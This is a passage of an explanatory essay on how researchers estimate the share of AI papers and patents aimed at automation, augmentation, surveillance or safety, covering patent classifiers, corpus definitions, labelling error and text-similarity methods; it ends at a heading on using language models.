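# Measuring what AI research is aimed at using papers and patents

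## What does it mean to say that AI research is aimed at something?

Scientific papers and patents are large public records of AI research. Economists and computer scientists have used them to estimate what share of this research goes toward particular ends. They have focused mostly on four: performing tasks in place of workers (automation), making workers more capable or their output more valuable (augmentation), watching people (surveillance), and making AI systems safe. Estimates of the same share can differ more than tenfold, partly because researchers mean different things by a study's aim.

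A government or foundation that wants to know where AI work is going has records of its own grants, but these cover only part of the work. The US government spent only about $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), and industry hired close to 70 percent of American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies seldom publish research budgets broken down by purpose. Products are also hard to trace. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) tried to trace military and surveillance uses of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. They concluded that a lack of public data often makes it impossible to follow a technology to a specific end product, so investigators rely instead on patents, military contracts or, in their own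 case, lists of conference sponsors.

Usage records are another option. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an index from the AI company Anthropic that classed 52 percent of tasks as augmenting, up from 47 percent in 2025. That figure describes what one company's customers do with a finished product, which may have little to do with what researchers are working on now. Papers and patents are public, dated and numerous, and they cover firms as well as universities. But sorting them by aim first requires a definition of what counts as an aim.

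### The direction of technical change

This funder is asking about what economists call the direction of technical change, which is the mix of inventions that people put effort into, as distinct from how much effort they put in overall. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) illustrates it with early twentieth-century chemistry. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch's advances led to synthetic fertiliser, which greatly raised crop yields, and to the large-scale production of more powerful explosives. Total spending on chemistry would not measure how effort was split between fertiliser and explosives.

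The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks. *The Theory of Wages* (Hicks, 1932) sorts inventions by how they change the marginal products of labour and capital, meaning the extra output from one more unit of each. A labour-saving invention raises the marginal product of capital relative to that of labour. Wages may still go up, but labour's share of income goes down. Hicks thought most inventions were of this kind because a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention". When labour becomes expensive compared with machinery, people look for ways to use less labour. He called the resulting inventions induced and the rest autonomous. He saw no reason for autonomous inventions to favour saving labour over saving capital, or the reverse. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, so induced inventions mostly saved labour.

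Hicks suspected that the predominance of labour-saving inventions was partly an "optical illusion", because they cause more social friction and so get noticed. He also warned that his "purely economic classification" of inventions need not match any scientific or technical one. Patent offices sort inventions by technical subject, so anyone using their headings to identify labour-saving or labour-assisting inventions has to work out how the headings relate to those categories.

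Modern theory treats direction as a choice about where to put researchers. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identified two forces behind the choice. The price effect draws invention toward scarce inputs, and the market size effect draws it toward abundant ones, where an invention has more potential users. In the 2023 version, scientists divide themselves between two technologies, and the number of inventions in technology *j* is

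N_j = η_j × S_j^(1/(1−δ))

where S_j is the number of scientists working on it, η_j is their productivity, and δ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output rises with the size of the field. If δ is 0, twice the scientists produce twice the inventions. If δ is one half, they produce four times as many. A field with two thirds of the scientists would then turn out four fifths of the inventions, assuming equal productivity. Counting inventions and counting effort can therefore give quite different pictures of the same research system, and papers and patents are counts of output.

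A funder might care about the mix of AI research because the market may get it wrong. Many economists would still leave it to the market, and they can point to a long list of governments that backed the wrong technology. Acemoglu agrees that competing firms and scientists are the best experimenters, but argues that their incentives can be skewed. Polluting technologies attract too much invention when nobody pays for the damage. Automation may also attract too much, because when a firm pays a worker more than the worker's time would be worth elsewhere, replacing the worker saves the firm more than it saves society. High profit margins also draw research toward some products, such as cures rather than prevention. Markets ignore effects on inequality, and firms may fail to coordinate on a better alternative. Prestige can also skew research, since many AI researchers regard matching human performance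 as the great prize. Kulveit and colleagues add that benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank AI systems, usually compare an AI working alone with a human working alone. These are reasons to suspect that AI research is tilted, but measuring how much requires a way to label what the research is aimed at.

### Four readings of "aim"

The label "aimed at" could describe at least four things: the work's stated purpose, what the method can do regardless of that purpose, what other people later use it for, and its effect on workers, the people under observation, or the safety of AI systems. A reader can find the stated purpose on the day of publication. Judging capability takes technical knowledge, later use takes years to appear, and measuring effect requires data on outcomes and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

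YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used program for finding objects, including people, in images, shows how far these can diverge. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) wrote that fast and accurate detection would let computers drive cars without specialised sensors, let assistive devices describe a scene to their users, and help make general-purpose robots possible. Of these stated purposes, the cars and robots suggest automation and the devices suggest assistance, although the people assisted need not be workers. Surveillance is not among the stated purposes.

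In *YOLOv3*, a later version of YOLO, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) asked what people would do with object detectors, and their answers included harvesting personal information and military use. A footnote discloses funding from Google and the US Office of Naval Research. A program searching for military vocabulary would flag this paper, even though Redmon and Farhadi raised the subject because it worried them. *YOLOv4* (2020) gives "human input reduction" as one thing a better detector would allow, which is an unusually plain statement of automation for a technical paper. So the stated purpose changes within one family of methods.

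Judging the research by capability gives yet another answer. The original program locates objects in an image and estimates the probability of each of twenty kinds of object, including people. It does this in a single pass through a neural network, so it can process 45 frames a second, fast enough for live video. It doesn't identify the people it detects. Whether that counts as surveillance depends on the definition. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) defines surveillance at its most general as gathering, extracting or attending to data connectable to other persons. Detecting people in live video comes very close to that, whatever the program's makers intended, but a definition that required identifying individuals would exclude it.

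If a paper's aim is defined by its later use, one paper can have several aims. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, robotics, video surveillance and augmented reality among YOLO's applications. A measure needs a rule for whether to count every use, count only the main one, or split the paper into fractions. Even a single use can be hard to classify. *Vision-Based People Counting and Tracking for Urban Environments* presents such technology as a tool for sociology and urban studies, and lists unauthorised surveillance among its risks.

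Effect is the hardest of the four to establish. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance, all meant to keep planes flying reliably and cheaply. The first guides untrained staff step by step and so lowers the pay of skilled mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, although it may also let novices compete with veterans. The third prepares mechanics to service spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types by their effect on workers and add that most real ones mix several types. Cameras can also be used to monitor workers, which neither replaces nor assists them. They describe a call-centre contractor in Colombia that uses computer vision to watch employees at home and flag them for eating at their desks or looking at a phone.

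Even a product already in use may be hard to score. Engineers using an assistant from the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time they spent on maintenance reports, but Acemoglu and colleagues had no data to assess its effect on wages. The text of a research paper is unlikely to provide such an answer. Most document-based measures therefore describe purpose, capability or later use, and readers who treat them as measures of effect are making a further inference.

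### What papers and patents record

Researchers at universities and companies write papers for other researchers to get credit for their results, which helps them win jobs and grants. Reviewers mainly check whether the result is new and sound. They have little reason to challenge the stated purpose, which often gets only a sentence or two in the introduction. Kalluri and colleagues defend using papers and patents as evidence because they are primary sources, whose writers must be willing to stand behind their accuracy. This argument is persuasive for the description of a method, but less so for a promised application that nobody has built yet.

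A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to twenty years from filing, in exchange for publishing how it works. A patent attorney normally drafts the text with the inventors, and an examiner at the patent office decides whether to grant the patent. The numbered sentences at the end, called claims, define what the right covers. A claim might cover, for example, a method of receiving a video frame, drawing a box around each person, and raising an alarm when a box crosses a line. The rest of the text describes the invention and often lists possible applications. Attorneys have good reason to make this list long, because adding to it takes little effort and may support a broader reading of the patent. The word "surveillance" in a claim is therefore much stronger evidence of purpose than the same word in a list of fifteen possible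 uses.

Patents also appear late, because offices generally publish an application about eighteen months after filing and can take years more to grant it. Because of this lag, *Analyzing the evolutionary trajectory of technological themes based on the BERTopic model*, a study of Chinese AI work, uses data only through the end of 2020, even though the search took place in March 2024.

Patent offices attach classification codes so that examiners can find earlier inventions on the same subject. The usual scheme is the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the European and US offices run together. One patent can carry several codes. Some CPC headings refer to a use. For example, G06V 20/52 covers image recognition for surveillance or monitoring of activities, and G06V 20/58 covers recognising vehicles, pedestrians and other moving objects from a vehicle. But there is no heading for inventions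 that replace a worker, which is the mismatch Hicks warned about.

Patents cite papers as well as other patents, and a patent that cites a paper is called a downstream patent of that paper. The citation shows that the applicant, the attorney or the examiner considered the paper relevant. The paper may have supplied a component of the invention, or it may be earlier work from which the invention has to differ. US applicants must disclose earlier work that they know to be material, so some citations are there mainly for legal protection. A citation therefore doesn't prove that the inventors built on the paper or that anyone sold a product. A researcher who uses a downstream patent as evidence of later use is relying on a second stated purpose, written by somebody else.

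### Shares, precision and recall

Most results in this field are shares, meaning the number of documents with a given label divided by the total number in the corpus, the set under study. What that total includes deserves as much attention as the label. For example, Kalluri and colleagues found that 79 percent of the 2010s computer vision papers cited by at least one patent had downstream surveillance patents, which is not a share of all computer vision papers from that decade.

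Nobody can read tens of thousands of documents closely, so a keyword list or a trained program usually labels them, which introduces mistakes into the numerator. For example, a hypothetical corpus might contain 1,000 AI papers, 50 of which are actually about safety.

| | Labelled "safety" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About safety | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not about safety | 20 | 930 | 950 |
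| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the fraction of labelled papers that should have the label, here 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the fraction of papers that should have the label and get it, 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the fraction of papers that shouldn't have the label but get it, 20 out of 950, or about 2 percent. The measured share is 6 percent and the true share is 5 percent. In general, the measured share equals the true share times recall divided by precision, so a mediocre labeller can measure a share close to the true one if its two kinds of error offset each other.

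That luck does not hold for rarer subjects. Given 1,000 papers of which only 5 concern safety, the same labeller, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would find 4 of them and wrongly add about 21 others. Precision would drop to 16 percent, and the measured share would be 2.5 percent, five times the true share. Precision measured on one corpus is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where the target is rarer.

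Even with perfect labels, the shares for automation, augmentation, surveillance and safety need not add up to 100 percent. Plenty of AI research, such as weather forecasting or protein structure work, may fit none of these categories, and some fits two. Garcia and Katirai describe a 2020 contest, with 151 participants, to reduce gender and skin-colour bias in face recognition, which some definitions of AI safety would include. AnyVision, which sells facial recognition for surveillance, paid for the prizes and helped label the images. An analyst who codes by stated purpose would label the contest as fairness, while one who codes by sponsor would label it as surveillance. A measure that allows several labels could count it under both.

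## Which papers and patents count as AI?

Any share of AI research depends on a count of AI research, and nobody keeps an official one. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither country's patent office has a category for AI patents. Research teams therefore define AI themselves before they label documents by aim, and their definition affects every share they calculate.

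### Codes and keywords

Patent codes are the easiest place to start because examiners have already assigned them. The best-known is G06N, a CPC heading for computing based on particular models, which includes neural networks, machine learning and expert systems. It also includes quantum computers, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Image recognition is mostly under G06V, and speech recognition under G10L, so a corpus built from G06N alone would leave out much of the computer vision that researchers need to study surveillance. Patent offices also revise their codes. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues could not reuse their earlier searches in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (2025) because so many of the headings had changed.

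Researchers can instead search the text for a list of keywords. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, tried a published list of more than 40 terms and found that four of them (machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition) were enough to retrieve most of the patents. Including "robot" is a problem for studies of automation because it can bring in machines such as a welding arm that repeats one fixed movement, which raises the share of AI patents that replace workers. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, separated patents from 1980 to 2019 into core AI, traditional robots and robots with AI built in. Patents for traditional robots grew gradually, while those for robots with AI built in began growing rapidly in the early 2010s, so including traditional robots changes the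 trend as well as the number of patents.

Many teams combine keywords with classification codes. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, does this, and OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) does much the same with a vocabulary designed to be easy to update as generative AI develops. Such searches tend to be precise but miss many relevant documents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used codes and keywords to count just over 10,000 AI patents and around 65,000 applications worldwide for 2020. Pairolero and colleagues compared these figures with the nearly 150,000 documents that a trained classifier identified for the same year from the US alone.

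### The US patent office's classifier

That classifier produced the AI Patent Dataset, which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first released in 2021. Its builders divided AI into eight technologies: machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, speech, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by random variation and selection. For each technology, they searched four classification systems and used only the documents that all four returned as positive examples, or seeds. For negative examples, they randomly selected documents that had no citation or family ties to the seeds and generally had different classification codes. They trained a neural network on abstracts, claims and citations to give every document a score between 0 and 1 for each technology. A document counts as AI if any of its eight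 scores reaches 0.5.

This definition is broad. Planning and control, for example, covers systems that generate plans to reach a goal, whether or not they learn from data. The training examples were also too easy, since the negatives came from far outside AI and few examples were borderline. On 368 documents from outside the training data, precision was 40.5 percent and recall 37.5 percent. Most patents labeled as AI were therefore not AI, but they nearly offset the AI patents that were missed, so the total was only about 7 percent too low. This makes the dataset better for counting AI patents than for sorting them by aim.

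People also find it hard to identify AI patents. On a random sample, patent examiners who specialise in AI had 82 percent recall but only 35 percent precision. Many applications describe a program that receives a signal, processes it and responds, and it's hard to say whether such a program counts as AI.

For the 2023 update, Pairolero and colleagues extended coverage to 15.4 million patents and applications. They switched to BERT for Patents, a language model trained on patent text, and added 1,147 borderline documents labelled by graduate students, along with examiners' labels and newer patents. The new version labels about 50 percent more documents as AI each year than the old one. Of the 2.6 million documents that at least one version labels as AI, 55 percent are labelled as AI by only one. Of the documents that at least one version labels as machine learning, 70 percent are labelled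 that way by only one, and about 42 percent of these are rated almost certainly machine learning by one version and almost certainly not by the other.

The new version is probably better than the original, but the evidence is thin. On a sample of disagreements from 2019, it had 68 percent precision and 79 percent recall, against 50 and 21 percent for the original, but these figures rest on only 30 documents. Reviewers also read 300 documents that only the new version had labelled as AI, and judged 39 percent of them to be AI. Each reviewer read a different hundred, and their individual rates ranged from 20 to 59 percent. Pairolero and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.86 to get a more accurate total. A cut-off of 0.93 gives the same total as the original, but with different patents.

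The dataset is also getting old. The USPTO's catalogue entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, was last modified in August 2025 but still lists 2023 as the final year. Because of the publication lag, the dataset can include few inventions that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Wu, Min and colleagues offer an alternative in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* and plan to update it continuously. They used patent codes to clean up the training labels, and their models substantially outperformed the USPTO's.

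### Four definitions applied to the same patents

Hötte and colleagues applied four definitions of AI to all US patents granted between 1990 and 2019: the keyword list, WIPO's combination of codes and keywords, the USPTO's original classifier, and a method based on citations to scientific research. About 732,000 patents met at least one definition, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.4 percent, met all four. For any two definitions, at most about 20 percent of the patents that met either one met both. In 2019, AI made up 3 percent of US patents by the narrowest definition and 17 percent by the broadest.

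| Definition | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth in yearly patents, 2010–2019 | Generality index | Share held by top four firms | The 10,062 common patents as a share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% | 0.81 | 11.7% | 18.6% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 302% | 0.76 | 16.2% | 6.3% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 91% | 0.77 | 17.4% | 5.7% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 107% | 0.73 | 17.7% | 1.7% |

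The last column illustrates the denominator problem, using the same 10,062 patents as the numerator in every row. If these were the only AI patents aimed at surveillance, one analyst would report that surveillance made up almost a fifth of AI invention and another would report less than a fiftieth, even though both had labelled the patents correctly.

Real cases are usually less extreme because a broader corpus brings in more of the target as well. If the broad corpus contains the whole of the narrow one, then

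broad share = w × narrow share + (1 − w) × share among the added documents

where w is the fraction of the broad corpus that was already in the narrow one. Suppose that fraction is one tenth, that 10 percent of the narrow corpus concerns surveillance, and that 1 percent of the added documents do. The broad share is then 1.9 percent. It would stay at 10 percent only if surveillance were equally common among the added documents.

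The definition of AI can even determine whether a topic's share rises or falls. Suppose surveillance patents tripled over the 2010s and all of them fell within both the keyword set and the USPTO set. Their share of the keyword set would have dropped by more than a third, because that set grew almost fivefold. Their share of the USPTO set would have risen by nearly half, because that set only doubled.

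The generality index measures how widely later inventions draw on AI. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of citations that come from each technical field, leaving out citations within the same field. The index is 0 if all the citations come from one field and approaches 1 as they spread across more fields. All four sets of patents score fairly high, with keyword patents highest and USPTO patents lowest. Hötte and colleagues conclude that every definition fits the idea of AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves quickly and is used across the economy.

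They also describe AI patenting as concentrated in a few firms under every definition. IBM, Microsoft and Google are always among the top five, and IBM alone has between 5 and 9 percent of company-owned AI patents. But most AI patents belong to others, whichever definition is used. The top four firms together hold less than a fifth, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squared shares of all firms, lies between 0.007 and 0.014. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 0.18. Concentration also did not rise steadily over the three decades.

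Other findings, including estimates of how much influence government grants have over AI invention, depend heavily on the definition. Between 2010 and 2017, public funding supported 22 percent of AI patents in the USPTO set and 52 percent in the science-citation set, which contains more university and pharmaceutical work.

### Reclassifying American and Chinese patents

Fang and colleagues set out to build a more accurate classifier and use it to compare the two largest producers of AI patents. They further trained PatentSBERTa, a language model adapted to patents, on four fifths of the AI Patent Dataset's labelled examples. It reached 97.0 percent precision and 91.3 percent recall on the remaining fifth. They dropped evolutionary computation, for which they had only 128 labelled patents.

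They compare these scores with the original dataset's 40.5 and 37.5 percent, but the two classifiers were tested on different kinds of documents. The new one was tested on held-back examples from the same collection of clear positives and deliberately distant negatives it was trained on, whereas the original was tested on documents from outside that collection. Hand checks had also found the collection's labels to be about 92 percent accurate, so part of the new score reflects agreement with labels that are sometimes wrong. A closer comparison is the USPTO's 2023 model for machine learning, which reached 83 percent precision and 94 percent recall on held-back training data that included some borderline cases. The new classifier may well be better than the 2023 model, but the improvement is unlikely to be anywhere near as large as the jump from 40 to 97 percent.

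There is better evidence in the citations. For two groups of patents A and B, Fang and colleagues calculated

R(A→B) = (share of A's outside citations that go to B) ÷ (B's share of all patents outside A)

and averaged it with the same ratio in the other direction. A value above 1 means more citations than chance would produce. Patents that only the new classifier called AI had stronger ties to patents that both classifiers called AI than those that only the USPTO's had picked. Their vocabulary was closer too, except in natural language processing. This suggests that the new list is a better one, although it can't establish the precision, and the new classifier helped to choose the patents used as the benchmark.

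The reclassification changed which patents count as AI, but the category remained large. AI accounted for 21.2 percent of US patents in 2023, because the model had been trained on the USPTO's broad set of technologies. The reclassification also made a like-for-like comparison with China possible. China granted nearly four times as many AI patents as the United States that year (183,302 versus 48,197), but AI's share of all patents in China was 20.5 percent, almost the same as in the US, so whether China appears to lead depends on whether one compares counts or shares. In 2014 the shares were 3 percent in China and 15 percent in the US. The mix of subfields is also similar, with planning, vision and hardware near the top in both countries.

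### The weight of Chinese filings

If an analyst pooled Chinese and US AI patents for 2023, about 79 percent would be Chinese grants, so a pooled share for surveillance or automation would mostly describe China. In the US patents that Hötte and colleagues studied, Chinese applicants account for only 1 or 2 percent, partly because the data stop in 2019 and partly because most Chinese inventors file at home. CSET's *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* reports that applications at the Chinese patent office grew by 500 percent from 2009 to 2019, and that 90 percent of them were domestic. US applications grew by 35 percent, and 48 percent were domestic.

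China also grants utility models, which are cheaper and shorter-lived than invention patents and don't go through the same full examination. It grants more utility models than invention patents, so a database that mixes them can greatly inflate the Chinese total. The names are easy to confuse, because an American "utility patent" is the ordinary, examined kind and corresponds to a Chinese invention patent. Fang and colleagues compare only American utility patents and Chinese invention patents. To avoid counting the same invention more than once, Guidetti and colleagues count patent families, which group filings for the same invention in different countries. But this doesn't reduce the weight of inventions filed only in China.

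Some economists suspect that subsidies have filled the Chinese record with low-value patents. Fang and colleagues looked at how share prices moved when firms disclosed patents and found that AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries, though Chinese patents were worth less overall. This finding is some reason not to dismiss Chinese filings, but the study covers only listed companies, and universities and state-owned enterprises produce many of China's AI patents.

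Translation can also cause a classifier to miss AI patents. Fang and colleagues trained their classifier on American patents and applied it to English versions of Chinese abstracts and claims. They checked the results using citations and vocabulary, both of which linked Chinese AI patents to American ones. These checks are less likely to reveal any Chinese AI patents that the classifier missed because translators used unfamiliar English terms.

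### Labels from a language model

Running a large language model on millions of documents is expensive, so Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation*, used one to create training data for a cheaper classifier. They started with nearly 100 million patent records and sorted them roughly by codes and keywords. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label a sample of the patents as AI or not AI, based on titles and abstracts. To save money, they trained a small classifier on about 60,000 of these labels and used it to screen out patents that were obviously not about AI. The team then trained and tested the final classifier on a million examples, half AI and half not. The dataset covers 1960 to 2020 and contains 2.36 million patents and 3.51 million papers.

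Domain experts separately labelled 6,000 patents as a check. On these, GPT-4 had 95 percent precision and 92 percent recall. The final classifier had 99 percent recall but only 81 percent precision, hardly better than the 80 percent from codes and keywords. Its precision was 96 percent on test examples that the pipeline itself had labelled, so much of its apparent accuracy came from reproducing the pipeline's labels. The classifier also wrongly accepted 16 percent of the patents that the experts had labelled as non-AI. At that rate, 100 million records would yield some 16 million false positives, far more than the whole final dataset. The experts' sample must therefore have been unusually hard, or the earlier filters must have removed most of the easy cases, and the classifier's precision on the full database remains uncertain.

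The dataset also links each paper to a patent. Gong and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its subject, and compared papers with patents using cosine similarity:

similarity = (v · w) ÷ (|v| × |w|)

Here v and w are the embeddings of the paper and the patent, and the score is highest when they point in the same direction. The method pairs each paper with the most similar patent filed in the same year or later, so there are exactly as many pairs as papers. Even a paper that no inventor read gets a match, so a count of linked papers would not measure how much research reaches industry. The links can suggest where a topic appears in industry, but they are weaker evidence of use than a patent that cites the paper.

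### Which papers?

Papers have no equivalent of the codes that patent examiners assign, so which papers count as AI depends largely on the collection searched. Broad indexes such as Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex cover journals and conferences in every discipline. An AI corpus drawn from them includes much applied work with an easily recognised purpose, such as papers in which hospitals test image classifiers, engineers predict machine failures or agronomists count crops from drones. It also includes many papers that mention machine learning only as a statistical tool.

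arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, is quicker and leans toward computer science, mathematics and physics. Authors choose a subject category when they submit, such as machine learning or computer vision, and moderators can change it. Counting by category is easy, but an AI paper on drug discovery may sit under biology, and habits of posting differ between fields and have changed over time. A rise in AI safety papers on arXiv could partly mean that safety researchers have started posting there.

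The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are narrower still. Each accepts several thousand papers a year, and reviewers mostly reward new methods. These papers show what the field's specialists value, but they underrepresent work on particular jobs and workplaces, which is often published in medical or engineering journals. A low share of worker-assisting research at NeurIPS might therefore reflect where such research gets published. Computer vision and language processing have their own large conferences, and leaving those out removes much of the research most relevant to surveillance.

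An analyst who merges these collections has to remove duplicates, since the same work can appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article. All three collections also favor work in English. The conferences publish in English, arXiv is overwhelmingly in English, and the big indexes cover English-language journals far better than Chinese ones. The Chinese research in these collections is mostly work written for an international audience, whereas Chinese patents enter the patent databases in bulk. A study that compares papers with patents may therefore be comparing different countries as well as different stages of research.

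## How is a document's aim read from its text and citations?

After choosing a corpus, researchers have to work out what each document is aimed at. No patent code means "replaces workers" or "makes AI safe", so they infer the aim from the document's wording or from the patents that cite it. Mistakes in these inferences carry over into the final share of documents with each aim.

### Keyword lists and human readers

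The simplest tool is a keyword list like those used to find AI patents, but with terms that suggest an aim. Kalluri and colleagues used one to search patents for surveillance terms. A list takes little effort to run and rerun, but it picks up some documents that don't have the aim and misses others that do. "Monitoring" may refer to watching a shopper or to checking a furnace's temperature, and a patent for a machine that replaces warehouse staff may mention only "throughput".

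Pelaez, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Text Analysis Using Generative Language Models*, looked for statements of public value in US AI patents, meaning promised benefits to people, organisations or ecosystems. They first filtered the 5.4 million sentences in 154,934 documents with a list of 320 terms, which left 73,813. From these they took 10,000 sentences for training and testing, including every sentence with the most telling terms, such as "privacy by design", but only 4.5 percent of those with the vaguest, such as "emotional state". The filter removes any statement that uses none of the 320 terms, and later steps cannot recover it.

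People can judge meaning, so most projects rely on human readers at some point. Two or more readers label the same documents separately, following written rules, and then compare answers. Three researchers on the Pelaez team agreed on 66, 56 and 78 percent of sentences in three batches of 50, and on 79 percent of a later batch of 1,000. They also contradicted their own earlier decisions. Much of the difficulty came from the concept itself, and they disagreed, for example, about whether a statement of private benefit could also express public value.

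The arguments led to a rulebook for labeling sentences. A sentence is "direct" if it presents the invention as serving a public value, and "contextual" if it mentions such a value without tying it to the invention. All other sentences get no label, including those about a better user experience or a company's own gains. Readers may not guess at benefits that the text leaves out, so the labels measure stated purpose.

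Raw agreement can mislead when a category is rare. Two readers who each label a random 2 percent of documents without reading any will still agree on about 96 percent of them, nearly always that the label doesn't apply. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for the two careless readers and 1 for perfect agreement. A high kappa means only that the readers apply the rules consistently, and the rules could still be bad.

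### Training a classifier

Reading is slow, so many teams label a few hundred or a few thousand documents by hand and train a classifier on them. The classifier adjusts its settings until its scores match the hand labels, then scores documents that nobody has read. CSET's count of AI safety papers relies on a trained classifier. Classifiers tend to fail on documents unlike the training examples, and they can learn to detect a topic that happens to accompany the aim instead of the aim.

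Labels that describe a patent's aim may be especially hard for programs to learn. *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (Emer, Lippi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs assign CPC codes, using 50,250 US patents from 2006 to 2017 for training and 10,000 from 2019 for testing. In every system, errors were worst in broad categories that cut across technical fields, most clearly in Section Y, which includes technologies for limiting climate change. A shortage of training examples explained only part of the difficulty. Automation and safety are aims that cut across technical fields in much the same way.

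A further-trained version of BERT for Patents labelled individual patents most accurately. It beat a fine-tuned language model with nine billion parameters and used between a tenth and a hundredth of the energy, although much larger language models might have done better. Both systems' errors distorted the number of patents credited to each technology and the rankings of countries and patent owners, but the language model's rankings were closer to the true ones. The classifier that scores best on single documents therefore may not give the most reliable totals.

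Weak supervision replaces most of the hand labels with rough rules. A researcher studying automation might write one rule that votes yes when a claim contains "without an operator", another that votes yes for certain robot codes, and a third that votes no when the text contains "assist the technician". A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is, weights the votes and gives each document a probable label. The researcher then trains an ordinary classifier on these labels.

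The model can estimate reliability without any correct answers by looking at how often the rules agree. Suppose three rules vote on every document, are right more often than wrong, and make independent mistakes. Suppose also that each is as accurate on documents that deserve the label as on those that don't. Let a be twice a rule's accuracy minus 1, and let c be the rate at which two rules agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Then c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

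a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ ÷ c₂₃)

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of documents, rules 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and rules 2 and 3 on 62 percent, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. a₁ is then 0.8, so the first rule is 90 percent accurate. The calculation is unreliable when rules tend to make the same mistakes, because their agreement on a wrong answer counts as evidence that they are accurate.

To clean up their training labels, Wu and colleagues borrowed from positive-unlabelled learning, which treats an unlabelled document as unknown rather than as a negative example. This suits labels of aim because a patent that doesn't mention workers may still describe an invention that replaces them.

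### Comparing texts by similarity

Researchers can also label documents by aim using embeddings, which Gong and colleagues used to pair papers with patents. A researcher describes the aim in a sentence or two, or picks some documents that clearly have it, and computes the cosine similarity between that text and every document in the corpus. Documents above a chosen score get the label. Some economists match patents to descriptions of job tasks in a similar way.

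An older method, TF-IDF, represents a text by a score for each word. The score is the word's share of the document multiplied by the logarithm of (all documents ÷ documents containing the word), so rare words count for more. But TF-IDF treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated, whereas an embedding from a neural network places them close together.

The choice of representation can change the answer completely. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics*, illustrate this with three imaginary patents, which they compare using two sets of text-based numbers and then using patent classes:

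| Pair | Text representation A | Text representation B | Patent class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Patents 1 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Patents 2 and 3 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0 |

A different pair is the most alike in each column. The measures also disagree on real data, the claims of US patents from 1836 to 2023. Patents issued in the same year became steadily less alike over a century and a half when measured with GTE, a modern embedding model, but TF-IDF showed them becoming more alike between 1850 and 1950, after which their similarity levelled off.

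Ganguli and colleagues used interferences to test which representation to trust. In these proceedings, the US patent office decided who was first when separate applicants claimed the same invention. The researchers formed 96,580 pairs from 440 applications, of which only about 300 were true interferences. At the cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, the top embedding model flagged 226 pairs, 168 of them correctly, while TF-IDF flagged 177, 110 of them correctly. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to miss as few true pairs as possible, the top model found 97 more true pairs but also flagged 1,804 more false ones. GTE did nearly as well as the top model, and historical records support GTE's version of the trend because they show that interferences became rarer over time.

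This test also shows how a popular accuracy score can hide failure on a rare category. The area under the ROC curve, which compares true-positive with false-positive rates, was 0.98 for TF-IDF and 0.99 for the best model. Both scores were high because almost any method can recognise tens of thousands of unrelated pairs. The area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.44 for TF-IDF and 0.65 for the best model.

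None of this establishes that embeddings can detect a document's aim. They mostly capture its subject, so descriptions of a tool that guides a mechanic and a robot that replaces one may have similar embeddings because both are about repairing engines. Embeddings may also miss parts of long documents. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI notes that a common type of embedding model reads at most about 512 tokens, or pieces of words. A patent description can run to many thousands of words, so the model may not read the passage on intended uses.

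### Asking a language model

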